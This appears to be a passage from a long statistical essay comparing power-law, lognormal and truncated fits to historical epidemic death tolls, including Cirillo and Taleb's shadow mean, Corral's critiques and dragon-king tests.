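Stumpf and Porter argued in 2012 that even a fit that passes may explain little without a mechanism. They suggested as a rule of thumb that the line should be straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. On a plot of the survival function, the vertical axis runs from 1 down to 1/n, so the rule requires at least 100 events in the tail. The 70 wars and 59 blackouts in the table are too few, as are the 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths.

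Stumpf and Porter also thought it far more important to know that a distribution is heavy-tailed than to know whether it is a power law. That is reasonable for events within the range of the record, where the competing curves nearly coincide. Beyond that range the curves can give very different estimates, as they did for magnitude 9.5 earthquakes, so the exact form matters a great deal.

### Power laws created by pooling

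All of these tests treat the events as draws from one distribution. Disaster records usually combine events from several distributions, and a mixture can have a power-law tail even when none of its parts does.

Suppose each of many sources produces events with exponentially distributed sizes, so that S(x) = e^(−λx), with a typical size of 1/λ. Let λ vary between sources according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. Averaging over the sources gives

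S(x) = (1 + x/b)^(−a)

For x much larger than b, this is a power law with α = a. Each source has a thin tail, and the exponent depends only on how common sources with a large typical size are. If a is 1 and b is 10,000 deaths, about 1% of events kill more than a million people. If the sources' typical sizes have an upper limit, the pooled tail must eventually fall exponentially too.

Ferres and Gonçalves tested this idea on 2.1 billion movements between phone towers by 4.4 million people in Chile in 2020. Earlier researchers had found that the distances people travel roughly follow a power law, and some concluded that each person moves in a scale-free way. The rival explanation is that trips within a neighbourhood, a city or a region each follow a distribution close to a lognormal, and that pooling them produces the power law.

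Large samples fail tests more easily than small ones, so comparing one person's trips with everyone's would be unfair. For each of 1,537 people with at least 300 recorded trips before lockdown, the study therefore compared the longest fifth of that person's trips with the longest fifth of an equally large random sample pooled from the whole population. The test rejected a power law for 52.9% of the individuals but only 16.7% of the pooled samples. The part of the tail that a power law could describe was also about three times longer in the pooled samples.

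The test assumes that a person's trips are independent, but people go back and forth between the same places. Ferres and Gonçalves checked whether repeated distances caused the rejections. Among 55 people with almost no repeats, the test still rejected the power law for 51%, compared with 13% of the matching pooled samples. This answers the objection about repeated distances, but trips can be related in other ways.

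The lockdown itself was less informative than the matched samples, so the argument rests mainly on those. They had expected removing long trips to raise α if the power law came from pooling, and α did rise, from 0.66 to 0.74. But changing only the mix of people in the pre-lockdown data had a similar effect, and so did simulations in which each person's trips followed a power law with a cutoff.

The pooled power law also disappeared in larger samples. In samples of one to three thousand trips, the longest 14% to 16% passed as a power law, but at 10,000 trips no part of the tail did. This does not fit well with the suggestion by Ferres and Gonçalves that the classic studies, with around 100,000 trips, were misled by their sample size. The individual distributions are not cleanly lognormal either, since almost nobody's trips passed an absolute test of either model, and a power law with a cutoff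 often fitted better in the middle range of distances. The study is good evidence that pooling makes a tail look more like a power law, but weaker evidence that no individual has one.

A list of historical epidemics pools far more varied sources, from medieval plague to modern influenza. If the mixture of diseases and living conditions stays the same, the pooled tail, whatever produced it, is still a fair description of the next epidemic. If the mixture changes, α can change too, even if each disease behaves as before. Fitting each disease separately is a weak check, because a fit to only 15 or 20 epidemics would pass nearly any test. As in the mobility study, the fair comparison is with fits to random groups of the same size from the whole list.

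## Testing the record of epidemic deaths

Two lists of historical epidemics are long enough to test. Cirillo and Taleb's list has 72 epidemics since 429 BC. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) lists 395 between 1600 and 1945, with a death toll, date and duration for 182 of them. Everyone who has fitted these lists finds a tail far heavier than an exponential. They disagree about whether it is a power law, mostly at sizes above 100 million deaths, where the record contains one epidemic. Below, size means total deaths unless the text gives a rate.

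### What each list counts as an epidemic

Cirillo and Taleb took most of their entries from Wikipedia's list of epidemics and used the average where sources gave a range. Marani and colleagues instead calculated each epidemic's intensity, which is its death toll divided by its length in years and by the world population when it began, expressed in deaths per thousand people per year. They argue that deaths per year determine how well health systems cope, and that intensity, unlike total deaths, has no upper limit.

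The two measures rank epidemics very differently. The third plague pandemic killed about 18.5 million people between 1855 and 1960, which makes it the fifth deadliest on Cirillo and Taleb's list. But its death rate over those 105 years averaged only about 0.14 per thousand people per year, compared with 5.7 for the 1918 influenza and 0.33 for the first 72 weeks of COVID-19.

The exponents for deaths and intensity can therefore differ. If the duration of an epidemic grows as s^γ, where s is its death toll, then its intensity grows as s^(1−γ), and the exponent for intensity is α/(1 − γ), where α is the exponent for deaths. For example, if an epidemic that kills ten times as many people typically lasts a third longer, γ is 0.125, and an α of 0.62 gives an exponent of 0.71 for intensity. The two teams found exponents of 0.62 and 0.71, but the match may be an accident, because Marani and colleagues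 point out that connecting the two distributions would require the joint distribution of size and duration, which nobody has worked out.

The lists also differ in what they treat as a single epidemic. Cirillo and Taleb have separate entries for the Ottoman plague of 1812–19, Caragea's plague of 1813 and the Maltese plague of 1813–14. Marani and colleagues merge outbreaks of the same disease that overlap in time, wherever they occur, which would make these three one epidemic with 365,000 deaths. The merged event is probably more useful for planning a global response, and the separate ones for a national health service.

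To describe how diseases behave without medical intervention, Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that were still active and those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. Because it is often unclear how an epidemic ended, they excluded all epidemics after 1945. Their list therefore omits the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. It also starts too late to include the Black Death and the epidemics that followed the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

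Cirillo and Taleb kept all of these. COVID-19 appears on their list with 133,500 deaths, its toll in April 2020, which is below the threshold of their fit. Its recorded toll had passed 3.5 million by mid-2021. Replacing the old figure with 3.5 million changes the Hill estimate of α above 200,000 deaths by a negligible amount, less than 0.01.

Another choice is whether to adjust death tolls for population. The Black Death killed about 35% of the people then alive, and Cirillo and Taleb calculate that the same share today would be 2.7 billion people. Corral questions whether the adjustment should use the world population, since the plague of Athens could only spread among Greeks, and whether deaths should rise in proportion to population at all. If deaths grew as the two-thirds power of population, as the sizes of the largest critical outbreaks do, the Black Death would correspond to about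 1 billion deaths today.

### Missing epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb's list of 72 epidemics has only the Black Death between a Japanese smallpox epidemic that began in 735 and the English sweating sickness that began in 1485. From 1485 to 2000, it has about one epidemic every ten years. At that rate, the 750-year gap would contain about 75. The world's population was smaller then, so there would have been fewer epidemics, but almost certainly more than one. By contrast, 11 of the 72 began in 2008 or later.

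Most of the missing epidemics are probably small. Corral notes that only two of the list's 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths are in its older half. In a history of epidemics in Spain, he also found ten between 1283 and 1800 that each killed more than 10,000 people and are not on the list. Spain is not special in this respect, so other countries' archives presumably hold records of many more.

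This kind of gap makes the tail look fatter than it is. Suppose the chance that an epidemic enters the list doubles with every tenfold increase in deaths, until it reaches 100%. Because log₁₀ 2 is 0.30, the recorded sizes then have a density proportional to x^(−1−α)·x^0.30, and the fitted α is 0.30 too low. A true α of 0.92 would be estimated as 0.62.

Cirillo and Taleb tried to allow for missing events with a jackknife. They made 10,000 copies of their data, removed between one and seven epidemics at random from each, and refitted the tail. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1. But random removal takes out large and small epidemics alike, whereas the archives have lost mainly small ones. If sizes follow a power law, the epidemics left after random removal follow the same power law, so the estimate changes only through noise. Corral points out that the jackknife can correct the bias of an estimator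 but not a bias in the data. The check shows that the result doesn't depend on a few particular epidemics, but it can't show how the missing ones would have changed it.

### Cirillo and Taleb's fit

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics from 200,000 deaths upwards. They first applied a transformation that accounts for the limit set by world population, but it changes even the Black Death's toll by less than 1%. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and the scale β at 1.17 million deaths. The chance that an epidemic past the threshold u exceeds x is then

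(1 + ξ·(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

With these values, the expression is a power law in x + 525,000, with α = 0.62. Adding 525,000 makes almost no difference for an epidemic with 100 million deaths, but it makes a large difference at 200,000 deaths, so the curve starts out much flatter than a pure power law.

That affects the calculation at the start, which assumed a pure power law above 200,000 deaths and gave an epidemic that reached that size a 6% chance of reaching 20 million. The curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted gives 13%. In the record, 4 of the 25 epidemics that reached 200,000 deaths also reached 20 million, or 16%. The fitted curve gives a 6% chance that an epidemic with 20 million deaths will reach 2 billion.

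The standard error gives an interval of about 0.6 to 2.6 for ξ, and 0.4 to 1.7 for α. The estimate of ξ is only 1.2 standard errors above 1, so the fit alone is weak evidence for an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data could point to a finite mean, but argue that the variance would still be infinite. That requires ξ to be at least 0.5, which is only just below the lower end of the interval.

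They also tested whether errors in the death tolls affect the estimate of ξ. In another 10,000 copies of the data, they changed each toll at random by up to 20% in either direction. The estimate was always above 1 and had a standard deviation of only 0.10. This is unsurprising because changing a toll by 20% moves its natural logarithm by about 0.2, while the logarithms of the 25 tolls have a range of 6.5.

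Cirillo and Taleb's own table shows much larger uncertainty, with a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza and 25 to 100 million for the Plague of Justinian. Errors that all go in one direction could matter more than independent ones. The Hill estimate of α above 10 million deaths is 1.05 with the lowest death toll for every epidemic and 0.60 with the highest. Cirillo and Taleb report that their conclusions hold for both the low and high death tolls at their own threshold, which includes more events.

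### Corral's lognormal

Corral first objected in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (July 2020), and then reanalysed the list at greater length. His longer article fits a pure power law with α = 0.34 to the 43 epidemics above 33,100 deaths, and a lognormal to all 72. The lognormal passes its goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.94 and covers five orders of magnitude, compared with 3.6 for the power law.

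The table compares the number of epidemics on the list with the number that each fitted curve predicts.

| Deaths of at least | On the list | Cirillo and Taleb's fit | Power law, α = 0.34 | Corral's lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 27 |
| 1 million | 18 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 million | 6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 million | 1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

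The pure power law predicts too many of the largest events. It implies that an epidemic with a billion deaths should already have happened, although fewer than a billion people were alive for most of the period. Its exponent is low because the list includes relatively few epidemics with less than a few hundred thousand deaths. These smaller epidemics may be rarer than a power law implies, or nobody may have recorded them. The other two curves fit about equally well.

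Corral then used the logarithmic coefficient of variation to test a power law against a lognormal above different thresholds. The lognormal was not a significant improvement for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths, but the test rejected the power law once he included smaller ones. This result gives little support to a power law among the largest epidemics, because simulated lognormal data behave in the same way. Across his simulated lists, the number of largest values for which the test did not reject the power law ranged from 3 to 68, with an average of 23.

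The estimate of α also keeps rising with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,100 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and 0.63 above 10 million. If the data are lognormal, the expected Hill estimate of 1/α has an exact formula:

σ·(φ(z)/Q(z) − z), where z = (ln u − μ)/σ

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With Corral's μ of 10.43 and σ of 3.60, the formula predicts an α of 0.35, 0.46 and 0.65 at the three thresholds. The match is very close, though not fully independent, because he estimated μ and σ from the same epidemics. Still, two parameters are enough to reproduce the behaviour of the tail from 33,100 deaths to the Black Death.

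Simulated lognormal data reproduced both the mean-excess plot and the maximum-to-sum plot. For the maximum-to-sum plot, Corral arranged ten simulated lists in the same chronological pattern as the real one, so that the largest epidemic in each came eleventh, as the Black Death does.

These results rule out a pure power law that starts at 33,100 deaths. They do not contradict Cirillo and Taleb's fit, which also bends below about a million deaths and becomes a power law only above that. Epidemics with 50,000 deaths therefore provide little evidence for or against their claim. Corral argues correctly that the record gives no reason to prefer the fat-tailed curve. He does not claim that the lognormal is the true distribution, and he expects that others, such as the stretched exponential, would fit as well.

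The lognormal fit also has a weakness, because Corral fitted it to every epidemic with more than 1,000 deaths, including the sizes at which the list is least complete. To test whether this affected the results, he repeated the analysis on the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which are spread more evenly over time and exclude the Black Death. The power law had α = 0.33 above 13,800 deaths, and the lognormal's σ fell from 3.60 to 3.13. Corral considers the two sets of results comparable, which is fair within the range of the data, but the two lognormals differ beyond that range. An epidemic that has killed 200,000 people has about a 1 in 150 chance of killing a billion under the original lognormal and about 1 in 370 under the second.

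### The list from 1600 to 1945

Marani and colleagues have more events in their dataset, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021). They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year and estimated ξ at 1.40, so α ≈ 0.71. The fitted curve describes the data over almost four orders of magnitude and is close to a pure power law above an intensity of 0.03. A later erratum, *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), changed their recurrence times but not this fit.

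For ξ in this range, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. This formula reproduces Cirillo and Taleb's standard error of 0.52. For 151 events it gives 0.20, so the interval for ξ runs from about 1.0 to 1.8. On its face, this is better evidence for an infinite mean than the shorter list provides.

The threshold seems too low, though. Many entries record only that an epidemic killed fewer than 10,000 people, and Marani and colleagues count all of those as below the threshold. But in 1700, when the world had about 600 million people, an epidemic that killed 5,000 in a single year had an intensity of 0.008, eight times the threshold. The fit therefore omits some epidemics that belong at its lower end. Marani and colleagues did find that their estimates hardly change for any threshold up to 0.02, a level that few epidemics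 with under 10,000 deaths could reach. But their curve implies that only about 64 epidemics exceed 0.02, and fitting only those would raise the standard error to about 0.3, which would reopen the question of whether the mean is infinite.

They also varied each intensity at random by up to 50%, which had little effect on the curve. This test is harsher than Cirillo and Taleb's but, like theirs, is limited by treating the errors as independent.

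Marani and colleagues compare the curve with the data but not with an alternative such as the lognormal. Joshua Blake, commenting on a post by Grilo (2024), *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, reported that a power law with a cutoff fitted the same data well. He wrote that the record has fewer of the most severe pandemics than a power law without a cutoff predicts, and he thought Marani and colleagues' plot of the fit showed this. A cutoff would make extreme epidemics much less likely.

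The top of the list cannot settle this objection. The published curve predicts 1.4 epidemics at least as intense as the 1918 influenza, so a list containing only that one would be well within chance. Evidence for a cutoff would have to come from the few dozen epidemics ranked just below the 1918 influenza, and a formal comparison of the two models would be more convincing than a plot or a comment.

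Marani and colleagues assume that the distribution of intensity has stayed the same since 1600 and that only the number of epidemics per year has changed. They support this by noting that a single curve fits the data well for many diseases over 350 years. But pooled data can follow a smooth power law even when subsets of the data do not, so the assumption needs to be checked separately for each period.

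Grilo used their data to estimate annual epidemic deaths as a share of world population from 1500 to 2023, and found an average decline of about 1% a year. Such a decline would be a reason to doubt that old epidemics are a guide to new ones, but about three-fifths of it comes from Grilo's adjustment for unrecorded deaths. Grilo scaled up the older figures by assuming that the data capture 10% of deaths in 1700, 22.5% in 1800 and 90% in 1900, percentages taken from earlier work on deaths in wars. Nine of the ten worst years after adjustment are in the sixteenth century, when Old World diseases reached the Americas. Jeff Kaufman noted in another comment that no population today is isolated, as the Americas were, from a larger one with many well-adapted diseases.

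### Influenza in the United States

National death statistics avoid the problem of missing epidemics. *Tail risks and infectious disease* (Campolieti, 2021) uses the annual US influenza death rate from 1900 to 2018, so size here means deaths per 100,000 people in a year. Doctors often record pneumonia as the cause of death when influenza led to the pneumonia, so Campolieti analysed death rates for influenza alone and for influenza and pneumonia combined.

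| Deaths counted | Threshold (per 100,000) | Years above it | ξ | 95% interval for ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 140 | 23 of 119 | 0.48 | 0.11 to 1.32 | 2.1 |
| Influenza only | 20 | 23 of 119 | 0.62 | 0.19 to 1.51 | 1.6 |

These intervals come from the profile likelihood, so they can be lopsided. The usual symmetric interval for influenza with pneumonia runs from −0.07 to 1.04, which includes an exponential tail. The point estimates suggest a thinner tail than the worldwide lists do, but the intervals overlap with both. The comparison is also loose because every year counts as an event here, whether or not it had an epidemic.

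The 23 years also don't come from a single distribution, because death rates from influenza and pneumonia fell steadily during the first half of the century. The years above 140 therefore come mainly from its early decades. The 1918 figure, 589.5, is still extreme. Under the fitted curve, a record of this length has only about a 1 in 6 chance of containing a year that bad.

Campolieti also gives a probability of about 0.10 for a rate of 233 per 100,000, but this applies only to years above the threshold of 140. For an arbitrary year, the fit gives a probability of 2%.

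A model in which the tail changes over time may suit influenza better. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models each year's death rate as a draw from a power law with an upper limit, where ξ declines after a pandemic until the next one. If that is right, a single ξ for the whole century is too low just after a pandemic and too high long after it.

### Where the fitted curves differ

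The record does exclude a thin tail. The 25 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list that killed more than 200,000 people exceed that threshold by 13.8 million deaths on average. If the excess followed an exponential distribution with that mean, half of them would have killed more than about 9.7 million people, but the actual median is 1.5 million. The chance that at least one of the 25 would be as large as the Black Death would be about 1 in 900. Planners who assume that epidemics vary moderately around a typical size are therefore wrong on any reading of the data.

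Choosing between a power law and a lognormal is much harder. The next table gives the local exponent of each curve, which is how steeply its survival function falls on a log-log plot at a given size.

| Deaths | Cirillo and Taleb's fit | Corral's lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 1 million | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 10 million | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 100 million | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 0.62 | 0.88 |

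Both curves steepen over the range of the data and are nearly identical between 1 and 10 million deaths. The lognormal then keeps steepening, while the power law does not. The two sides therefore disagree about epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, and the Black Death is the only one in the record.

A positive ξ is not enough to distinguish a power-law tail from a lognormal one. The inverse hazard rate, S(x) divided by the density, has slope ξ at every size under a generalised Pareto distribution. Under Corral's lognormal, the slope is 2.6 at 200,000 deaths, 1.6 at 10 million and 1.05 at a billion, and it approaches zero only at sizes far larger than the human population. A generalised Pareto fit to epidemics of between 200,000 and 138 million deaths should therefore give ξ well above 1 under either model.

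Filling the medieval gap in the record, as Corral urges epidemiologists and historians to do, would improve the lower part of the curve and could change the exponent. It would not help much in distinguishing a power law with an exponent of 0.62 from a lognormal, which has a steeper tail. That would take more than a hundred epidemics with over 100 million deaths each.

Corral suggests a different kind of evidence, the day-by-day or month-by-month growth of each death toll. Such data exist for recent epidemics. Unlike a list of final tolls, they would also show whether growth ends at a constant rate in large epidemics, as a power law from halted growth requires.

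## Deciding where the power law ends

Even if we accept Cirillo and Taleb's power law for epidemics, it cannot hold for arbitrarily large death tolls. With α = 0.62, about 1 in 700 epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths would go on to kill more than 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. The probabilities must fall faster than the power law before deaths reach that number. Below, size means total deaths.

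Analysts often fit an unbounded power law even when the risk is bounded. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that such models often fit catastrophic losses better than the alternatives, and that adding a bound can give varying or even misleading results. Leaving out the bound has little effect on the estimated chance of a moderately large event. But it makes the average useless, because when α is below 1 the average depends heavily on the largest possible size, H. With α = 0.62, reducing H by a factor of ten reduces the average by a factor of about 2.4.

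### Ways to impose a limit

The simplest method is hard truncation, which sets the probability of sizes above a maximum H to zero and scales up the probabilities below H so that the total is still 1. This assumes that the power law holds up to H and that the missing events would have been spread over all the smaller sizes.

Another method counts every event that would have exceeded H as an event of size H. This suits a company's losses. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) gives the example of a bank worth $10 billion, for which losing $15 billion has the same effect as losing $10 billion. For epidemics, the method would assign a small but definite probability to everyone dying.

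An exponential taper multiplies the power-law density by e^(−x/θ), as in the models of giant earthquakes. Above a size of about θ, which can be far below H, events become increasingly rare relative to the power law.

### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb transform the data instead of cutting the curve. If m is the smallest size on the list, each death toll x becomes

z = m − H·ln((H − x)/(H − m))

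For tolls far below H, z is almost equal to x, but z grows without limit as x approaches H. With H at 7.7 billion, the Black Death's toll barely changes, but a billion deaths become 1.07 billion and 7 billion become 18.5 billion. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution with no upper limit to z, then converts the fitted curve back to x, which cannot exceed H. The average of x is therefore finite even if the average of z is infinite.

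Cirillo and Taleb call this average the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. Using the shadow mean for these epidemics raises the average for all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

The argument for using the shadow mean is that a short record of fat-tailed events usually lacks the largest ones, so its average is usually too low. For wars, Taleb estimates that the true mean is probably at least three times the sample mean. His estimate uses the same transformation, which *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied to 565 conflicts. The paper notes that none of them killed more than 19% of the world's population, so the limit does not show in the data.

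In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) transform the data instead of truncating the curve because they object to the abrupt "cliff" that truncation leaves at the upper bound H. Their formula has no fitted parameter, so the usual methods of extreme-value theory work on the transformed data z without modification.

In a test on 1,000 simulated losses from a truncated power law with α = 0.8, the shadow mean was 5,922, close to the true mean of 5,940, while the sample mean was 3,516. The match was partly luck, because the fitted α was 0.82, and the correct value of 0.8 would have given a shadow mean of about 6,900, which is 16% too high.

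The published mean of 20.1 million deaths also looks inconsistent with the curve fitted to epidemics. The formula for the mean depends on the scale of the generalised Pareto distribution. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the fitted scale β is 1.17 million, which gives a mean of about 57 million. A mean of 20.1 million requires a scale of about 211,000, which belongs to a version of the curve that covers all 72 epidemics, so the published figure is closer to the mean that the fit implies for the whole list.

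### Corral's objection

Corral (2024) argues in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that the transformation is arbitrary and not smooth at all. The paper uses a pure power law for z above 200,000 deaths, with α = 0.62 and H = 8 billion.

Under that power law, z exceeds 8 billion in about 0.14% of epidemics. The transformation has to fit all of these below H. It maps a z of exactly 8 billion to the death of 63% of humanity, and every larger z to between 63% and 100%. In this model, 60% of the epidemics that kill more than 63% of humanity kill more than 90%, and a quarter kill more than 99.99%.

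The density shows the problem clearly. With u as the threshold of 200,000 deaths, it is approximately

f(x) = H/(H − x) · α·u^α / z^(1+α)

As x approaches H, the first factor goes to infinity, while the second shrinks only slowly because z grows logarithmically. The density therefore has an infinite spike at H, where everyone dies. A plot of the survival function doesn't show the spike, because the function falls to zero at H. In this model, about 40% of the average death toll comes from the 1 in 700 epidemics that kill more than 63% of humanity, and nothing in the data or in epidemiology supports the 1 in 700 figure.

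Corral then calculated the average under other limits, keeping α the same. The variants of Cirillo and Taleb's transformation apply their formula to x^k instead of x.

| How the tail ends | Average deaths, given more than 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Exponential taper, θ = 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Variant transformation, k = 0.1 | 3.9 million |
| Exponential taper, θ = 800 million | 6.6 million |
| Exponential taper, θ = 8 billion | 16.3 million |
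| Hard truncation at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| Variant transformation, k = 0.5 | 20.7 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| All larger events counted as 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Average of the epidemics on the list | 14.0 million |

Taleb and Cirillo argued that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, but here it gives a lower one. This is because truncation spreads the missing 0.14% of probability over all sizes, most of them small, while their transformation moves it to the largest sizes.

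The lowest figure in the table is hard to reconcile with the historical record, because with a taper at 80 million deaths, 25 epidemics would have only about a 2% chance of including one as large as the Black Death. The other rows are harder to rule out. The exponent matters more than the cutoff. If events above 8 billion deaths are counted as 8 billion, the average is about 190 million deaths with α = 0.4 and 2.3 million with α = 1, and both values of α are within the confidence interval for Cirillo and Taleb's fit.

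The death tolls of real epidemics with R well above 1 can cluster near a limit equal to the number of people infected multiplied by the fatality rate. An epidemic that infects 80% of 8 billion people and kills 1% of those infected causes 64 million deaths. Death tolls would cluster near 8 billion only if the diseases infected almost everyone and killed almost everyone they infected.

### How the cutoff grows with the system

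Physicists usually handle such limits with finite-size scaling, which Corral considers the right framework here. The idea is that the cutoff depends on the spatial extent of the system, L, in a regular way. The density is

f(x) ∝ x^(−(1+α))·G(x/L^d)

where G is roughly constant when its argument is small and falls quickly when it is large. The power law therefore ends at a size proportional to L^d. The exponent d depends on how the process fills the space available to it, and α and d together determine how the average grows: as L^(d(1−α)) when α is below 1.

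The value of d can differ from the dimension of the space, as it does in percolation, where sites on a square grid are occupied at random. At the critical density, the largest clusters of neighbouring occupied sites grow as L^1.896, while the grid's area grows as L². A grid ten times wider has 100 times the area but a cutoff only 79 times larger, so the largest clusters fill a smaller share of it.

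The gap between the cutoff and the number of places is much wider for a critical branching process on a tree, because the cutoff grows as the square of the tree's depth while the number of places grows exponentially with depth. A tree that doubles at each of 20 levels has about 2 million places, but its cutoff is on the order of 400.

Corral expects d to be below 2 for epidemics. People cluster in towns, so population grows more slowly than area. He also expects cases to grow more slowly than population, as they do in well-mixed critical outbreaks, where the limit on outbreak size grows as N^(2/3). World population would then be a poor estimate of the cutoff, and the true average would be lower than the shadow mean.

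This argument applies to epidemics near the critical point, and the largest pandemics were too big to be simple critical outbreaks. If R is well above 1, the cutoff grows in proportion to population. I therefore think finite-size scaling is a good guide to outbreaks of diseases that spread poorly, but a doubtful one for pandemics.

Measuring d would require the location of every death in many epidemics. Researchers could divide the map into squares of width L = 100 km, count each epidemic's deaths x in each square, and plot the distribution f(x) of the counts. They would then repeat this with L = 200 km, 400 km and so on. If finite-size scaling holds, a single pair of values for α and d makes all the curves coincide when x^(1+α)·f(x) is plotted against x/L^d.

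The historical lists give only one total for each epidemic, and the method assumes that different epidemics share the same exponents. Simulations could replace the missing data if researchers knew which model has the same exponents as real epidemics, but nobody does. Records of one disease on islands or in cities of different sizes would be an easier place to start, though they would give d only for that disease.

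### What 72 epidemics can show

Most of the proposed curves are almost identical up to about a billion deaths. A record can distinguish them only if it contains events of at least that size. If each epidemic exceeds x with probability S(x), the chance that at least one of n epidemics does is

1 − (1 − S(x))^n

Corral starts the power law at 1,000 deaths, the smallest size on the list. The probability that an epidemic kills at least 1 billion people is then S(1 billion) = (1,000/1 billion)^0.62, or about 1 in 5,000. The chance of at least one that large among 72 epidemics is about 1%.

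That calculation understates the chance, because a power law that starts at 1,000 deaths predicts only about 3 epidemics above 200,000 deaths, but the list has 25. Starting from those 25 gives a chance of about 12%, and Cirillo and Taleb's fitted curve, which starts out flatter, gives about 25%. All three estimates ignore the smaller populations of the past. Corral's conclusion still holds, because one epidemic above a billion deaths would not distinguish a pure power law from one with a hard truncation at 8 billion. The truncated version predicts about 28% fewer epidemics of that size, and detecting the difference would take around 50 of them.

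Formal tests for a limit have the same problem. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a test that estimates the probability that an event would exceed the limit if the power law continued past it. If the estimate is zero, the data show no sign of truncation. For epidemics with a limit of 8 billion, the true probability would be about 0.0014, so the limit would be expected to remove only about 0.04 events from a sample of 25 epidemics, which no test could detect.

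Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless because the answer depends on the chosen model, and that analysts should measure risk in other ways. One option is the probability of exceeding a given death toll. An epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths has a 2.2% chance of exceeding 100 million under the pure power law, 2.0% with hard truncation and 1.9% with a taper at 8 billion. The cutoff makes little difference unless the taper begins much lower. With a taper at 800 million, the chance is 1.2%.

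### When the largest events are too frequent

The tail can also bend upward. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls extreme events "dragon-kings" when a different mechanism amplifies them, making them larger or more frequent than the power law for smaller events predicts. When a composite material slowly breaks under constant stress, the energies of the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest crack before it. Paris is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, which Sornette attributes to centuries of centralised government.

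If disasters have dragon-kings, extending a power law from small events underestimates the risk. In epidemics, an obvious candidate is the separate group of very large outbreaks that forms when R is above 1. In *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems*, Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza (2023) work out when a self-tuning system produces such a group. In one of their models, an infection spreads through a network. The chance of transmission rises by ΔE before each outbreak and falls by ε with each infection.

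When the chance of transmission exceeds its critical value, an outbreak takes off with a probability proportional to the excess. On average, the excess reaches about √ΔE before an outbreak takes off, and that outbreak must then infect about √ΔE/ε people to remove it. If ordinary critical outbreaks removed the excess instead, their cutoff would have to be about (ΔE/ε)². The separate group of outbreaks appears when (ΔE/ε)² is larger than √ΔE/ε, which happens when ΔE is well above ε^(2/3). Simulations of 100,000 outbreaks on networks of 5,000 nodes matched this boundary.

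The condition gives another reason to doubt that measles on the Faroe Islands was critical. In a well-mixed population, each birth raises R by as much as each infection lowers it. With 830 births and one infected traveller a year, ΔE would be 830ε. Ignoring constant factors, that is at least 27 times ε^(2/3) for a population of 28,200, so the large epidemics should have formed a separate group. More frequent arrivals would weaken this conclusion.

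In engineered networks, the distribution of failure sizes may depend on whether the strongest components can fail. According to *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (2017), failure sizes follow a power law if strong components cannot fail. In its own model, where they can, any initial failure above a critical size spreads to the whole system.

*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) gives a simple test for a dragon-king. If events are ranked by size, with x₁ the largest, and their sizes follow a power law, the quantities k·ln(x_k/x_(k+1)) all have the same exponential distribution, whatever α is. The test divides the value for the largest event by the average of the others. The paper treats a ratio far above 1 (p < 0.10) as evidence of a dragon-king and a ratio far below 1 (p > 0.90) as evidence of a cutoff.

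The natural log of the ratio of deaths in the Black Death (137.5 million) to deaths in the Plague of Justinian (62.5 million) is 0.79. The average for the other epidemics above 200,000 deaths is 2.71. Dividing 0.79 by 2.71 gives 0.29, with a p-value of 0.75, so the Black Death is neither too large nor too small for a power law. Using only the five epidemics above 10 million deaths gives a p-value of 0.66.

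Adjusting for population makes the two plagues look more unusual. Scaled to today's population, Cirillo and Taleb's figures are 2.7 billion and 2.2 billion deaths for the two plagues, and 283 million for the next largest epidemic, the Antonine Plague. But testing the top two together against the next 22 still gives a p-value of about 0.4.

Such tests can disagree. In British city sizes, Pisarenko and Sornette found that London was a dragon-king by this test and, narrowly, by a second one. Moscow and Saint Petersburg were anomalous only by the first. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, compared the largest events with a confidence band around the fitted curve. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, summarise the results for insured catastrophe losses between 1990 and 2004. Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attacks of 11 September 2001 were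 ordinary tail events when the curve was fitted only to the upper tail, but the two largest were outliers when it was fitted to all the losses. The second result may only mean that one power law does not describe both small and large losses.

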